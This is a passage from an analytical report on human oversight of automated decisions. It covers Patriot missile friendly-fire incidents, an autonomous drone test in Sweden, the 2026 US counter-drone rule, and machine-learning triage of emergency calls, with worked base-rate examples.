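Training instead concentrated on drills that crews could learn by rote. A crew that performed every step correctly counted as ready for combat, although the drills did little to prepare it for a track that made no sense. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions, and after 1991 it reduced the training and experience of its crews. This, together with Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds, encouraged automation bias. Crews that could not judge the software's classifications had little choice but to accept them, so having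 them in the control station added very little human control.

Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all or nothing. A crew could let the software run the engagement or stop it, but had little opportunity to correct a single doubtful step, such as the classification, and leave the rest to the software.

Hawley had warned the Army about much of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This account comes from Hawley himself, and the path to an accident is easier to trace afterward. But the Defense Science Board (2005), an independent panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, that crews had learned to trust the software, and that neither suited the conditions in Iraq.

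The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees up to a point, but he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an "unreasonable performance expectation". He is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. If he is right, an extra approval button would achieve little. Operators would need better information and an active role before a crisis, so that they already understood the situation when the software prompted them for a decision.

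### What changed

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, first withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries now needed its specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the restriction was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

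The Army later tried moving the firing decision from the crew in the truck to a larger team at battalion headquarters, the Fire Coordination Center. The team would have a better picture of the airspace but would also have to decide in time. In a 2006 test of the new arrangement and new software, simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that had led to real ones in Iraq were still too frequent, according to Hawley. The test crews had not reached the required standard in training, so it was hard to tell how much of this the new arrangement caused.

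Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot is sometimes wrong. Training came to include situations like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews to query the software about its classifications. But by 2017 courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really good at this one. In 2018 the Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E, evaluated later software that included improvements to combat identification and to a newer form of IFF.

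In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. The IFF check would probably have revealed the Tornado's fault hours before anyone on the ground had to judge whether the aircraft was hostile.

Friendly fire remains a danger even with modern equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. The cause was still under investigation when Fabey reported the loss in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, so the incident can't be counted for or against automation.

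### One missile among thousands of flights

During 30 days of war in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board. That ratio, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged, is the most important number for judging Patriot's performance.

Suppose that 10 missiles and 40,000 friendly flights pass through an area. Software recognises every missile and wrongly classifies only one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. With *M* missiles, *A* friendly flights, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

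*dM ÷ (dM + fA) = 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%.*

The software correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights, but four out of five of its alarms are false. For 90% of its alarms to be real, it could misclassify only about one friendly flight in 36,000.

The record from 2003 has the same pattern. US batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those shootdowns made up 18% of the batteries' 11 engagements. The software could therefore have produced excellent results in tests on ordinary flights, even though a crew that saw an alarm on its screen would have had good reason to doubt the alarm.

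The share of false alarms was probably even higher for anti-radiation missiles, the type of alarm that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. Central Command's list of Iraqi munitions, as Arms Control Today reported it, included ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, every such alarm was false, however good the software. The RAF's board concluded that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

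Even when an alarm is probably false, the crew may be right to fire, because a missile that hits a crowded camp could kill many more people than a Tornado carries. This is the strongest part of the argument from speed. But the crew can often wait. Suppose there are 50 alarms during the war, as in the example, and each Patriot launch has a 90% chance of hitting its target if the crew fires at once. If the crew waits 20 seconds, 35 of the 40 friendly aircraft turn or slow down and reveal what they are, but the chance of a hit falls to 80%.

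| Policy | Missiles destroyed | Friendly aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 9 | 36 |
| Wait 20 seconds | 8 | 4 |

Waiting lets one more missile through and saves 32 aircraft. That seems clearly worthwhile if the missile carries a conventional warhead and is heading for a half-empty depot, but it might not be if the warhead could be chemical, a possibility the coalition took seriously in 2003.

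IFF can reduce the number of aircraft mistaken for missiles without adding any delay. If 95% of the 40 misclassified aircraft answered the query, two would still look like missiles, compared with ten if 75% answered. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

But in a massed attack, automatic fire is the better choice. If 100 missiles arrive within a few minutes and only 100 friendly aircraft are nearby, the same software raises about one false alarm for every 1,000 real ones. A crew that needed 12 seconds for each decision would take 20 minutes to deal with all the missiles. Hawley, despite his criticism, supports automatic fire against such attacks.

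It therefore makes sense to choose the mode according to the ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft, and to change it as the war changes. Another option is to allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, whose paths hardly resemble an aircraft's. This would have protected the Tornado but not the F/A-18, whose pilot died when batteries in that mode responded to a false track.

### A drone that chose its target

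Patriot's software ranks objects by the danger they pose to something it defends, whereas software on a small drone tested in Sweden in January 2026 ranked objects by their value as targets. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects on a snow-covered test range, chose an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. The drone belonged to a programme of BAE Systems Bofors, the Swedish subsidiary of a British arms company. Scaleout Systems, a firm from Uppsala, supplied the AI.

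TechRadar writes that there was no human involvement in the whole process, but its own account shows that people made several of the decisions.

| People | Software |
|---|---|
| Drew the map it relied on | Detected and identified objects |
| Set the mission and its parameters | Worked out where they were |
| Pressed the button to start | Ranked them and chose one |
| Kept a pilot on standby, connected throughout | Flew to it and carried out the strike |

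The pilot did not intervene, so the drone was acting by exception. This was level 6 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale if the pilot had a realistic chance to stop it, and closer to level 7 if not.

TechRadar does not explain who decided what made a target valuable. People may have written a list that put engineering vehicles above lorries, in which case the software only had to recognise what it saw and apply the list. If it instead learned to rank targets from examples, it had considerably more discretion, and people would have found its choice harder to predict.

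The companies' public accounts don't settle such questions either. According to TechRadar, BAE's release on the event describes a three-day gathering of about 20 start-ups and technology companies, with a visit from Sweden's defence minister, but doesn't mention the strike. A single reported success shows that the drone can do this, but it is weak evidence of reliability without a count of failed runs or wrongly identified objects.

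Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates about military AI go wrong when they lump different systems together. They distinguish between software that recommends targets, "last mile" targeting that guides a weapon with limited autonomy or a lost connection, and weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. The Swedish drone belongs in the last group because nobody picked out the engineering vehicle before the drone did. Israel's Harpy, an earlier weapon of this kind in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose locations were unknown at launch. Harpy can locate a radar by its signal, but the Swedish drone had to use a camera to tell snow-covered vehicles apart.

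Jamming is a better argument than speed for giving the drone this authority, because a drone that needs approval can't strike once an enemy has cut its radio link. Speed matters little, since an engineering vehicle on the ground is not about to hit anyone. The test did not demonstrate the advantage under jamming, because the link worked throughout. In a real attack, the jamming that made autonomy useful would also prevent the standby pilot from stopping the drone.

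Misclassification is at least as serious for such a drone as for Patriot. Suppose its software wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a military target. It makes no such mistakes on a test range with no civilian traffic, but on a road with five army vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones, it flags ten civilian vehicles, twice the number of real targets. The best protection may therefore be the map that people draw beforehand, because the drone will wrongly flag far fewer vehicles in an area that civilians have already left. The map does not protect a family that drives back into the area after the drone has taken off.

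TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* describes a planned network of sensors and drones along 3,500 kilometres of NATO's eastern border. AI would fly the drones and track threats, while human operators would decide on each strike. Major Ben Schiff, the US Army's product manager for the project's data network, justifies the automation by pointing to a shortage of pilots: "We can't fly a million drones at the same time." That is a good reason to automate the flying, but operators who don't have to fly the drones can still decide whether to attack.

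### What the rules require

Patriot in automatic mode and the Swedish drone both count as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, but the directive treats them differently. A US weapon like the Swedish drone would normally have to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before it entered service. Supervised weapons that defend manned bases against very fast or massed attacks are exempt. The exemption fits the argument from speed fairly well, since it covers the cases where a person would be too slow.

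The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and that show the system's status. This requirement might have saved the F/A-18's pilot, because an officer who could see that his batteries were in automatic mode would have been much less likely to order the launchers to ready.

The demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to apply. Hawley recalls that Patriot operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Developers and commanders considered it met even when it meant little more than having somebody at the console. The newer phrase could come to mean as little unless the Pentagon attaches a measurable test to it, such as how many false alarms the crew rejects in a realistic exercise. President Trump's order of June 2026 to update the directive was an opportunity to add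 one, though his stated aim was faster adoption of AI.

International rules are weaker still. On 5 September 2026, the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. TechRadar reports that the text is not binding and that the United States and Russia pushed through late changes, including some to the section on human judgment and control. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

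Her coalition wants a binding ban or strict limits, so any voluntary text would probably have disappointed it. But her complaint deserves attention because some of the changes were to the section on human judgment and control. That section would most directly affect whether a pilot on standby is enough, or whether a person must look at the vehicle before the drone drops its charge.

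## The US counter-drone rule of 2026

Since 1 July 2026, a US rule has allowed state and local officers with federal training to jam, take over or destroy a drone that threatens a crowd, a prison or a power station. Diplomats have not settled whether a person must look at a target before a machine acts on it, but under this rule a trained officer must judge the danger and give the command. The rule is much less strict about whether a person or a machine decides which drone the officer examines first.

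### Why police got the power

A local officer who disabled a drone used to risk breaking several federal laws. Shooting one down could violate laws against destroying aircraft, hacking its controls could count as computer fraud, and even intercepting its signals could count as wiretapping. In 2018, Congress gave the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relief from these laws for some protective work. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended similar relief to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies if their staff completed federal training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

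Security agencies had warned about several malicious uses of drones. US Customs and Border Protection reported that criminal organisations used drones to watch and evade its officers. The Federal Bureau of Prisons reported that gangs used them to deliver drugs, weapons and phones to inmates. The most serious warning was that somebody might use a drone to drop a bomb or spray poison gas on a crowd.

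Many drones fly where they shouldn't, but the figures don't measure how many are dangerous. Sightings at prisons rose from 23 in 2018 to 479 in 2024, according to the legislative news site Legis1, though guards may also have become better at noticing them. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that DHS and the FBI had recorded more than 600 incursions into restricted airspace around US World Cup venues by 20 June. If all of them came after the opening match on 11 June, each of the 11 host cities averaged five or six a day. The count would include hobbyists who hadn't heard about the restriction as well as attackers.

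DOJ and DHS put the rule into force before asking for public comments, though US agencies normally have to ask first. They cited the 180-day deadline Congress had set and urgent public safety needs, according to *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Preparing for the Next Megaevent* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds the World Cup, the country's 250th anniversary and the limited number of federal teams. The shortage of federal teams is the most convincing reason. The World Cup is less convincing because it had started 20 days before the rule took effect, and only officers who had finished the training could act under the rule.

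### What counts as a threat

An officer needs a "credible threat" before using what the law calls mitigation, which means disrupting, seizing, disabling or destroying a drone. DHS's rule, *6 CFR Part 124*, defines a threat as credible if a reasonable person with the officer's training and knowledge at that moment would conclude that the drone poses "an articulable risk" to people, a facility or asset, a large event, critical infrastructure or a prison. Articulable means that the officer can put the reason into words, so a hunch isn't enough.

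The reason might be that the drone is in closed airspace, is heading for the crowd, has ignored a warning or has something unusual strapped underneath. One strong sign can be enough. Earlier flights over the same prison can support the case, but the officer also needs a sign that this particular drone is a risk now. Activity that the First Amendment protects, such as filming a protest, may not count at all.

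The certified personnel closest to the situation must make this judgement in real time. They must choose the least disruptive method that will work, and should warn the drone's pilot first if they have the time and equipment. Before disabling a drone, they must weigh the threat against the danger from falling debris, lost radio communications and harm to other aircraft. If stopping the drone would endanger the public more than the drone does, they must leave it alone. For example, an officer who finds a hobbyist's camera drone above a full spectator stand should probably wait until it is over the car park before disabling it.

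### Who gives the command

A certified operator "must be the individual who directly executes the mitigation command or function", so a certified officer can't supervise while an uncertified colleague does it. To become certified, officers take a two-week residential course at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Alabama (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems). They also need an ordinary remote pilot's certificate.

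The same section of the rule lists "threat triage and prioritization" among support functions, next to communications and administration. Staff who do this work need whatever training their own agency prescribes. If their equipment intercepts drone signals, they also need the FBI's certificate in detection and warning. According to ASIS International, the online course for the certificate takes about 90 minutes and ends with a 20-question test, which requires a score of 80% to pass.

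The wording requires trained personnel to perform the support functions, which implies that people do the ranking. It doesn't mention software that ranks drones. A police force could reasonably assume that a trained employee who runs such software meets the requirement, even if the employee doesn't know how the software ranks the drones.

A senior official at the agency must approve each operation in advance by signing a plan. The plan can last up to 30 days, or 365 at a fixed site such as a prison. That official cannot also be the mitigation operator. The rule's opening sections, in DHS's *Purpose and scope*, also protect the operator from pressure during an operation. A commander of any rank can order the operator to hold back, but cannot order action against a drone the operator has judged harmless. The agency cannot punish an operator who refuses in good faith. Contractors can maintain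 the equipment but cannot operate it or decide what is a threat.

These provisions leave the decision with one identifiable officer, not with an organisation as under the proposed Part 108. They are also stricter than the arrangements for Patriot in 2003, when an officer could trigger a launch without knowing he had approved one.

### Nothing on automatic mitigation

The rule has no provision on automatic mitigation, such as jamming a drone without a person's command, and its definitions do not rely on the words "autonomous" or "artificial intelligence". Other provisions still exclude most equipment that works this way. If a jammer switched itself on after ten seconds unless somebody stopped it, no certified individual would have executed the command, and an officer's silence would not count as a finding that the drone is dangerous. The rule therefore allows action by consent, level 5 on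 the Sheridan–Verplank scale, and appears to rule out action by exception.

The rule is harder to apply to a jammer that stays on. Suppose an operator judges one drone to be a threat and starts a mode that disrupts every drone within range for the next ten minutes. Under the rule, "activating an RF-emitting system" (one that transmits radio signals) counts as taking a mitigation action, so a lawyer might argue that she personally executed every disruption that followed. But if a second drone arrives five minutes later, the jammer disrupts it before anybody has judged whether it is a threat. That seems to break the requirement to find a present risk from the specific aircraft, though the rule has no express clause to settle the question.

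The rule requires the operator's decision to be reasonable but sets no minimum time for making it. An operator who approved without real review would leave much the same paperwork as one who made a careful assessment.

When someone's life is at imminent risk, an agency may skip the usual advance coordination with federal bodies, but it still needs a certified operator. The rule does not bind federal agencies or local officers working on FBI task forces, because separate policies cover them.

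### The approved equipment

Police may use only the types of technology on a federal list. A second list names specific products by make, model and hardware version, and once it has entries for a type of technology, police must choose from them. ASIS International reports three types at the start:

- detection by intercepting the signals between a drone and its controller
- taking over those signals to command the drone
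- jamming.

The product list had 21 systems from seven vendors. Six federal bodies maintain both lists, which are on the FBI's portal for law enforcement, according to DRONELIFE (2026).

To join the product list, a system that transmits must pass an evaluation of its effects on other radio users and on aviation safety. The rule doesn't describe any test of how well a system ranks drones. An agency must record the software version it uses, but it needs new coordination with aviation and radio regulators only if an update materially changes the system's radio emissions or could affect aviation safety. A vendor could therefore rewrite the ranking formula without either regulator reviewing it. The update might still trigger a new evaluation for the product list if the evaluators considered ranking part of performance, since the exemption for minor updates doesn't cover performance changes.

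All three technologies work by radio, so they cannot jam or take over a control signal that travels through a cable. Roborounds told the departments that jamming had pushed armies in Ukraine to control drones through fibre-optic cable. The company develops anti-drone projectiles, so it has an interest in saying this.

### Three drones and one operator

Three drones might appear at once over a full football stadium with one certified operator on duty. Software would rank them by how soon they would arrive.

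| Drone | Distance | Speed | Time to arrival | Carries | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 m | 20 m/s | 60 s | Camera | 1 |
| B | 700 m | 10 m/s | 70 s | Canister | 2 |
| C | 400 m | Hovering | None | Camera | 3 |

The operator needs 45 seconds to assess a drone. She has to find it with a camera, check that it isn't an authorised aircraft, and work out where it would come down. Taking control takes another 10 seconds. She starts with drone A, which is in closed airspace, is flying straight at the crowd and has ignored a warning. She judges it a credible threat and takes it over after 55 seconds, when it is 100 metres away. By then drone B is 15 seconds from the stands, which is too little time for her to assess it, and it reaches them with its canister.

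If the software had given more weight to what the drones were carrying, it would have ranked drone B first. The operator would have taken control of B after 55 seconds, 150 metres short of the stadium. Drone A would have arrived five seconds later and filmed the match. The operator's skill, procedure and soundness of judgement would have been the same. The order of the list determined which drone got through, even though the law treated the list only as support.

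The software was also working. Ranking drones by time to arrival is sensible, and TCAS uses much the same measure to warn airline pilots, but it doesn't measure how much harm a drone could do.

Let *p* be the chance that the software puts the most dangerous drone first, and *q* the chance that the operator stops a dangerous drone once she looks at it. If she has time for only one,

*chance of stopping the most dangerous drone = p × q.*

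With *p* at 70% and *q* at 95%, the chance is 66.5%. A perfect operator would raise it only to 70%, while improving the ranking to 90% would raise it to 85.5%. The rule requires two weeks of training to improve *q* but sets no standard for *p*.

Nothing in the rule stops the operator from ignoring the list and beginning with B, but she would have to find a reason to do so while her time to deal with A was running out. A colleague with a second camera could help by glancing at all three drones and telling her about the canister. That colleague would also be doing triage, and might need only the 90-minute course.

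### Few operators to share the work

A second certified operator would solve the problem in this example, because one could take A and the other B, but few agencies have two. By 1 July 2026, the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. At most 15 of those agencies could have had a second trained officer, so at least 31 had only one. An agency can borrow operators from another under a mutual aid agreement, but it would have to arrange that before the match.

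The centre is the only body that can certify mitigation operators. Lawfare, which publishes on national security law, accepts the case for a single standard but criticises teaching it through a single federal programme. The first class, in November 2025, had about 12 graduates. Mike Torphy, who leads the FBI's programme, said in July 2026 that he expected to train about 150 people a year. According to FedScoop, he later expected another 250 mitigation officers by the end of the next fiscal year.

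Even 250 more would be few for a country with thousands of police forces. Torphy expects most agencies to settle for detection, since a mitigation programme can often cost around $500,000. Those agencies will be able to rank drones but not stop them, so the ranking would mainly determine where they send officers to look for the pilot and when they call for help.

### What the records would show

The police would have to tell the FAA about the takeover of drone A within five minutes, or as soon as practicable, and file a report with the FBI and DHS within 48 hours. The report must describe the threat, the equipment and its software version, the effects of the action and any anomalies. It must also state how many drones the system detected, which would be three for this match, and how many the police acted against, which would be one.

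Investigators would go through everything if B's canister sprayed the crowd, but if its valve jammed and the drone flew home, the report would describe a success in which A was identified, judged and safely brought down. The report does not have to include the order in which the software ranked the drones, or when the operator opened each one. The agency could mention B as an anomaly, but only if somebody had noticed the canister.

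The agency must also keep an audit trail of each use of its powers, and the basis for it, for at least six years. That record would show why the operator took over A, but it would not have to include the reason nobody assessed B.

The agency may even have to delete some of the evidence. To find a threat, a system may need to process the control signals of every drone in range. According to DHS, when a drone turns out not to be a threat, the agency must delete its signals as soon as practicable. This is a reasonable protection for hobbyists who did nothing wrong. But nobody determined that B was harmless, and the rule doesn't say how to treat a drone that nobody assessed. If an agency took a low rank to mean "no threat", it would delete the data it needed to discover the mistake. Even without that misreading, it could normally keep the signals for no more than 180 days.

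These limits usually don't apply to radar tracks and camera footage, because police could collect them lawfully before the Act. The rule allows but doesn't require an agency to store them with the software's rankings and the times when the operator opened each drone, without keeping anything that identified a pilot. Staff could then replay the match and see that B had been second on the list with a canister in plain view.

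A federal audit might not find the error either. DOJ's audits will cover reports, advance notices and agency policies, and the rule doesn't mention ranking logs. Those who knowingly skip the required federal coordination or notifications can be fined up to $100,000, but an agency whose software ranked a dangerous drone too low would not have broken either requirement.

### Airports, phone companies and public scrutiny

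In its 4 September comment on the rule, the American Association of Airport Executives asked DHS and DOJ to confirm that airports could keep using their existing detection equipment without coming under the rule (AAAE, 2026). It also asked for more training places, better information about police operations near airports, and an explanation of the standards officials use to evaluate counter-drone systems. The request about standards is the most relevant to threat ranking, though the association's stated concern was disruption to airports.

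The wireless industry has a similar complaint. In July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, issued four measures to let police use the equipment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the industry's trade group, has asked the FCC to reconsider them. CTIA objects to jammers on the product list and to the lack of defined standards for getting on it. If a jammer's signal spilled over into phone frequencies, customers of CTIA's members could lose service. That danger is different from a poor ranking, but published tests would help with both.

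Before Congress passed the Act, a statement on civil liberties in the U.S. Senate record of a May 2025 hearing called for anyone with counter-drone powers to publish an annual count of mitigations, non-compliance and disruption to constitutionally protected flights. It also called for state open-records laws to apply to local police. The rule addresses the privacy concerns fairly fully, with limits on interception, storage and sharing, but does less to allow public scrutiny. Agencies send their reports to federal officials, who compile them for Congress, and must take the steps available under state law to keep sensitive operational details out of public-records releases. Residents would therefore have little information about how often the police assessed the wrong drone first.

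The comment period closed on 4 September, and a copy of the regulation from 9 September still had the interim text. Among other things, DOJ and DHS had asked how long agencies should keep data and whether operators' certificates, which currently have no end date, should expire. The police powers end on 31 December 2031 unless Congress extends them.

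## Emergency calls, their ranking and the launch of drones

Like the police operator with three drones on her screen, ambulance dispatchers may have more people needing help than they can attend to at once. Software now helps some dispatchers recognise what is wrong with a patient and choose who gets the next ambulance. In some cities, it can also launch a drone towards an emergency without a person sending it.

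### One call, second by second

On 9 December 2021, a 71-year-old man in western Sweden had a cardiac arrest while shovelling snow outside his home. His wife found him, and an emergency physician who was passing by started chest compressions. A drone then brought an automated external defibrillator (AED), which can shock a heart back into a normal rhythm. The times below come from Schierbeck, Svensson and Claesson (2022), *Use of a Drone-Delivered Automated External Defibrillator in an Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

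| Time | Event | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:43 | The dispatch centre answers the call | Dispatcher |
| 10:05:28 | The drone's pilot gets an alert | Software, from the dispatcher's coding of the call |
| 10:05:39 | An ambulance gets the call | Dispatcher |
| 10:06:51 | The drone takes off | Pilot and air traffic control |
| 10:08:46 | The AED reaches the ground 10 metres from the patient | Software flew the route, and the pilot chose the spot |
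| 10:09:53 | The ambulance reaches the address | Crew |
| 10:10:58 | The patient gets the first shock | The AED analysed his heart rhythm, and the physician gave the shock |
| 10:11:42 | The ambulance crew reaches the patient | Crew |

The flight was part of a larger study by Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2023), *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival*, in which software alerted the pilot if a call came from the right area and the dispatch centre had coded it as a suspected cardiac arrest or as resuscitation in progress. Dispatchers sent ambulances manually, so the drone's alert usually went out a few seconds earlier, and in this case it went out 11 seconds earlier. The pilot still had to act on the alert, and the drone stayed in its hangar until air traffic control gave approval, which took 20 seconds. The drone then flew itself beyond the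 pilot's line of sight while the pilot monitored it, and the pilot picked the spot and winched down the AED.

The automated external defibrillator (AED) had more authority than the drone. It allows a shock only if it detects a heart rhythm that a shock could correct, so a bystander who can't read an electrocardiogram can still use it.

The man recovered fully, but Schierbeck, Svensson and Claesson don't credit the drone with saving him. The shock came only 44 seconds before the ambulance crew reached him, and the researchers think the physician's prompt chest compressions probably mattered a great deal. The call was also unusually easy for the dispatcher, because someone was already resuscitating the patient when it began. Often the caller is frightened and doesn't know what is wrong, so the dispatcher has to work it out from the caller's description.

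### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service, whose dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, answers about 130,000 emergency calls a year. It tested software that estimates how likely a cardiac arrest is, every second during a call, based on the words spoken so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, an alert can appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of these alerts that ran for 16 months from September 2018. The software processed 169,049 calls and missed another 57,000 because its servers were overloaded. Among the calls it processed, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did but raised many more false alarms.

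| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers checked the calls against Denmark's cardiac arrest registry and, after further exclusions, compared 654 real arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The alerts also didn't make dispatchers faster or significantly change how often callers got instructions for chest compressions.

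The trial had little room to find an improvement. It included only calls that the software had flagged, and unaided dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in those calls. Following every alert would have added only 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had chosen the size of the trial to detect a difference of 10. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7, so the alerts could still have a useful benefit, though not a dramatic one.

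The dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since more than four in five were false. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software gave no explanation for its predictions. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was breathing couldn't find out which words had triggered the alert. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the software. In 22 calls, the dispatcher failed to recognise an arrest despite a correct alert. Airline pilots often responded to TCAS in the same way.

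### Should the software send the ambulance?

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. Where they did recognise an arrest with the alert on screen, they would have done so about 20 seconds sooner. These figures are a fair argument for letting the software send the ambulance itself.

Acting on every alert would have added less work than the false alarm rate suggests. The software raised 4,283 false alerts in the trial, but almost two thirds of those calls got the full cardiac arrest response anyway. Acting on the rest would have meant 1,519 extra responses and 2.7% more ambulance dispatches, or about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised. If recognition raised a patient's chance of survival from 5% to 10%, the 54 additional arrests would yield about three more survivors, at roughly 560 extra responses each. That seems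 worthwhile when ambulances are idle, but much less so when other patients are waiting for them. A full response also includes a vehicle with a physician on board, and Copenhagen presumably has fewer of those to spare.

Sending an ambulance is easy to reverse, so the software could send one at once and let the dispatcher recall it a minute later, after a few more questions. The dispatcher would have time to think before overruling the software, unlike the drone operator with 4 seconds to react.

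But dispatching an ambulance 20 seconds earlier gets it to the patient only 20 seconds sooner. In the first minutes, the patient needs chest compressions, and a dispatcher who doesn't believe the alert won't tell the caller to start them. Getting the full benefit of the software's accuracy would require letting it instruct the caller directly, which would give it much more authority. Some callers would then give compressions to a person whose heart was beating. Dispatchers already take some of that risk when they follow guidelines and encourage resuscitation for any patient who is unconscious and not breathing normally.

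The software should be able to add a response but never cancel one, because it missed 15% of the cardiac arrests in the trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews a later analysis that linked missed arrests to misleading descriptions, reports of normal breathing and language barriers. If the software could downgrade calls, people who speak poor Danish might wait longest.

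### Choosing who waits

The Copenhagen software assessed each call separately. In two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, researchers tested software that compared patients who were already waiting. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from 2021 to 2024 and covered 1,245 occasions when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients needed it.

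The dispatcher selected the patients to compare and pressed a button. In half of the comparisons, chosen at random, the software marked the patient it rated most at risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it wasn't. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose which patient to send the ambulance to. The researchers counted the choice as correct if that patient turned out to have the highest score, or tied for it, on a standard scale based on vital signs such as pulse and temperature.

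| Who chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers alone | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the software | 68.3% |
| Software alone (estimate) | 72.2% |

The software nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance. However, the result barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers admit that a different random seed in their handling of missing data could have changed whether it was significant. They also stopped the trial before reaching their planned sample of 1,500. Some dispatchers may have rerun comparisons in which the software's choice was hidden, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

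Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the software's choice 80.9% of the time. They had asked for the comparison themselves, which may have made it easier to accept than an alert that interrupts a call. But they followed the software's orange choices almost as often as its red ones, even though the red ones were right 78.5% of the time and the orange ones 67.4%.

The trial suggests a promising way to divide authority between software and dispatchers. The researchers estimate that 71.8% of choices would have been correct if the software had decided when it was confident and dispatchers had decided the rest. That is almost as good as letting the software decide everything, even though it would have decided only about half of the cases. However, the estimate doesn't cover cases in which something other than medical risk mattered, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold or an ambulance much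 closer to one address, because dispatchers had to exclude these before each comparison. Software that sent ambulances on its own would need to spot those cases too, and nobody tested whether it could.

### The rarer the illness, the worse the alarms

A Norwegian model for recognising strokes has produced promising results but is still far from a usable system. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, combined transcripts of calls to the emergency centre in Bergen with patients' medical records. The model recognised 81.0% of strokes and correctly ruled out 79.6% of other calls. It also identified 9 of 14 strokes that the centre had missed.

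Strokes made up 23% of the 2,980 calls in the researchers' dataset, so more than half of the model's alarms were for real strokes. The Bergen centre handles about 56,000 emergency calls a year. If 1% of those were strokes, the model would raise about 450 true alarms and 11,300 false ones, which is too many false alarms to let it send ambulances. The researchers haven't deployed it, and they plan to adjust the threshold for an alarm. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more strokes.

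Most of the research is at a similar stage. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, and only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. In another 11, researchers developed models on past calls but didn't test them on independent data from elsewhere. Two of the 18 used large language models. In one, researchers gave GPT-4o Mini scenarios, and its choice of which ambulance request should come first matched that of paramedics 76.5% of the time. In the other, several language models simulated conversations between callers and dispatchers. Neither study shows how such a model would perform when a real caller is screaming.

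### Drones that answer 911 calls

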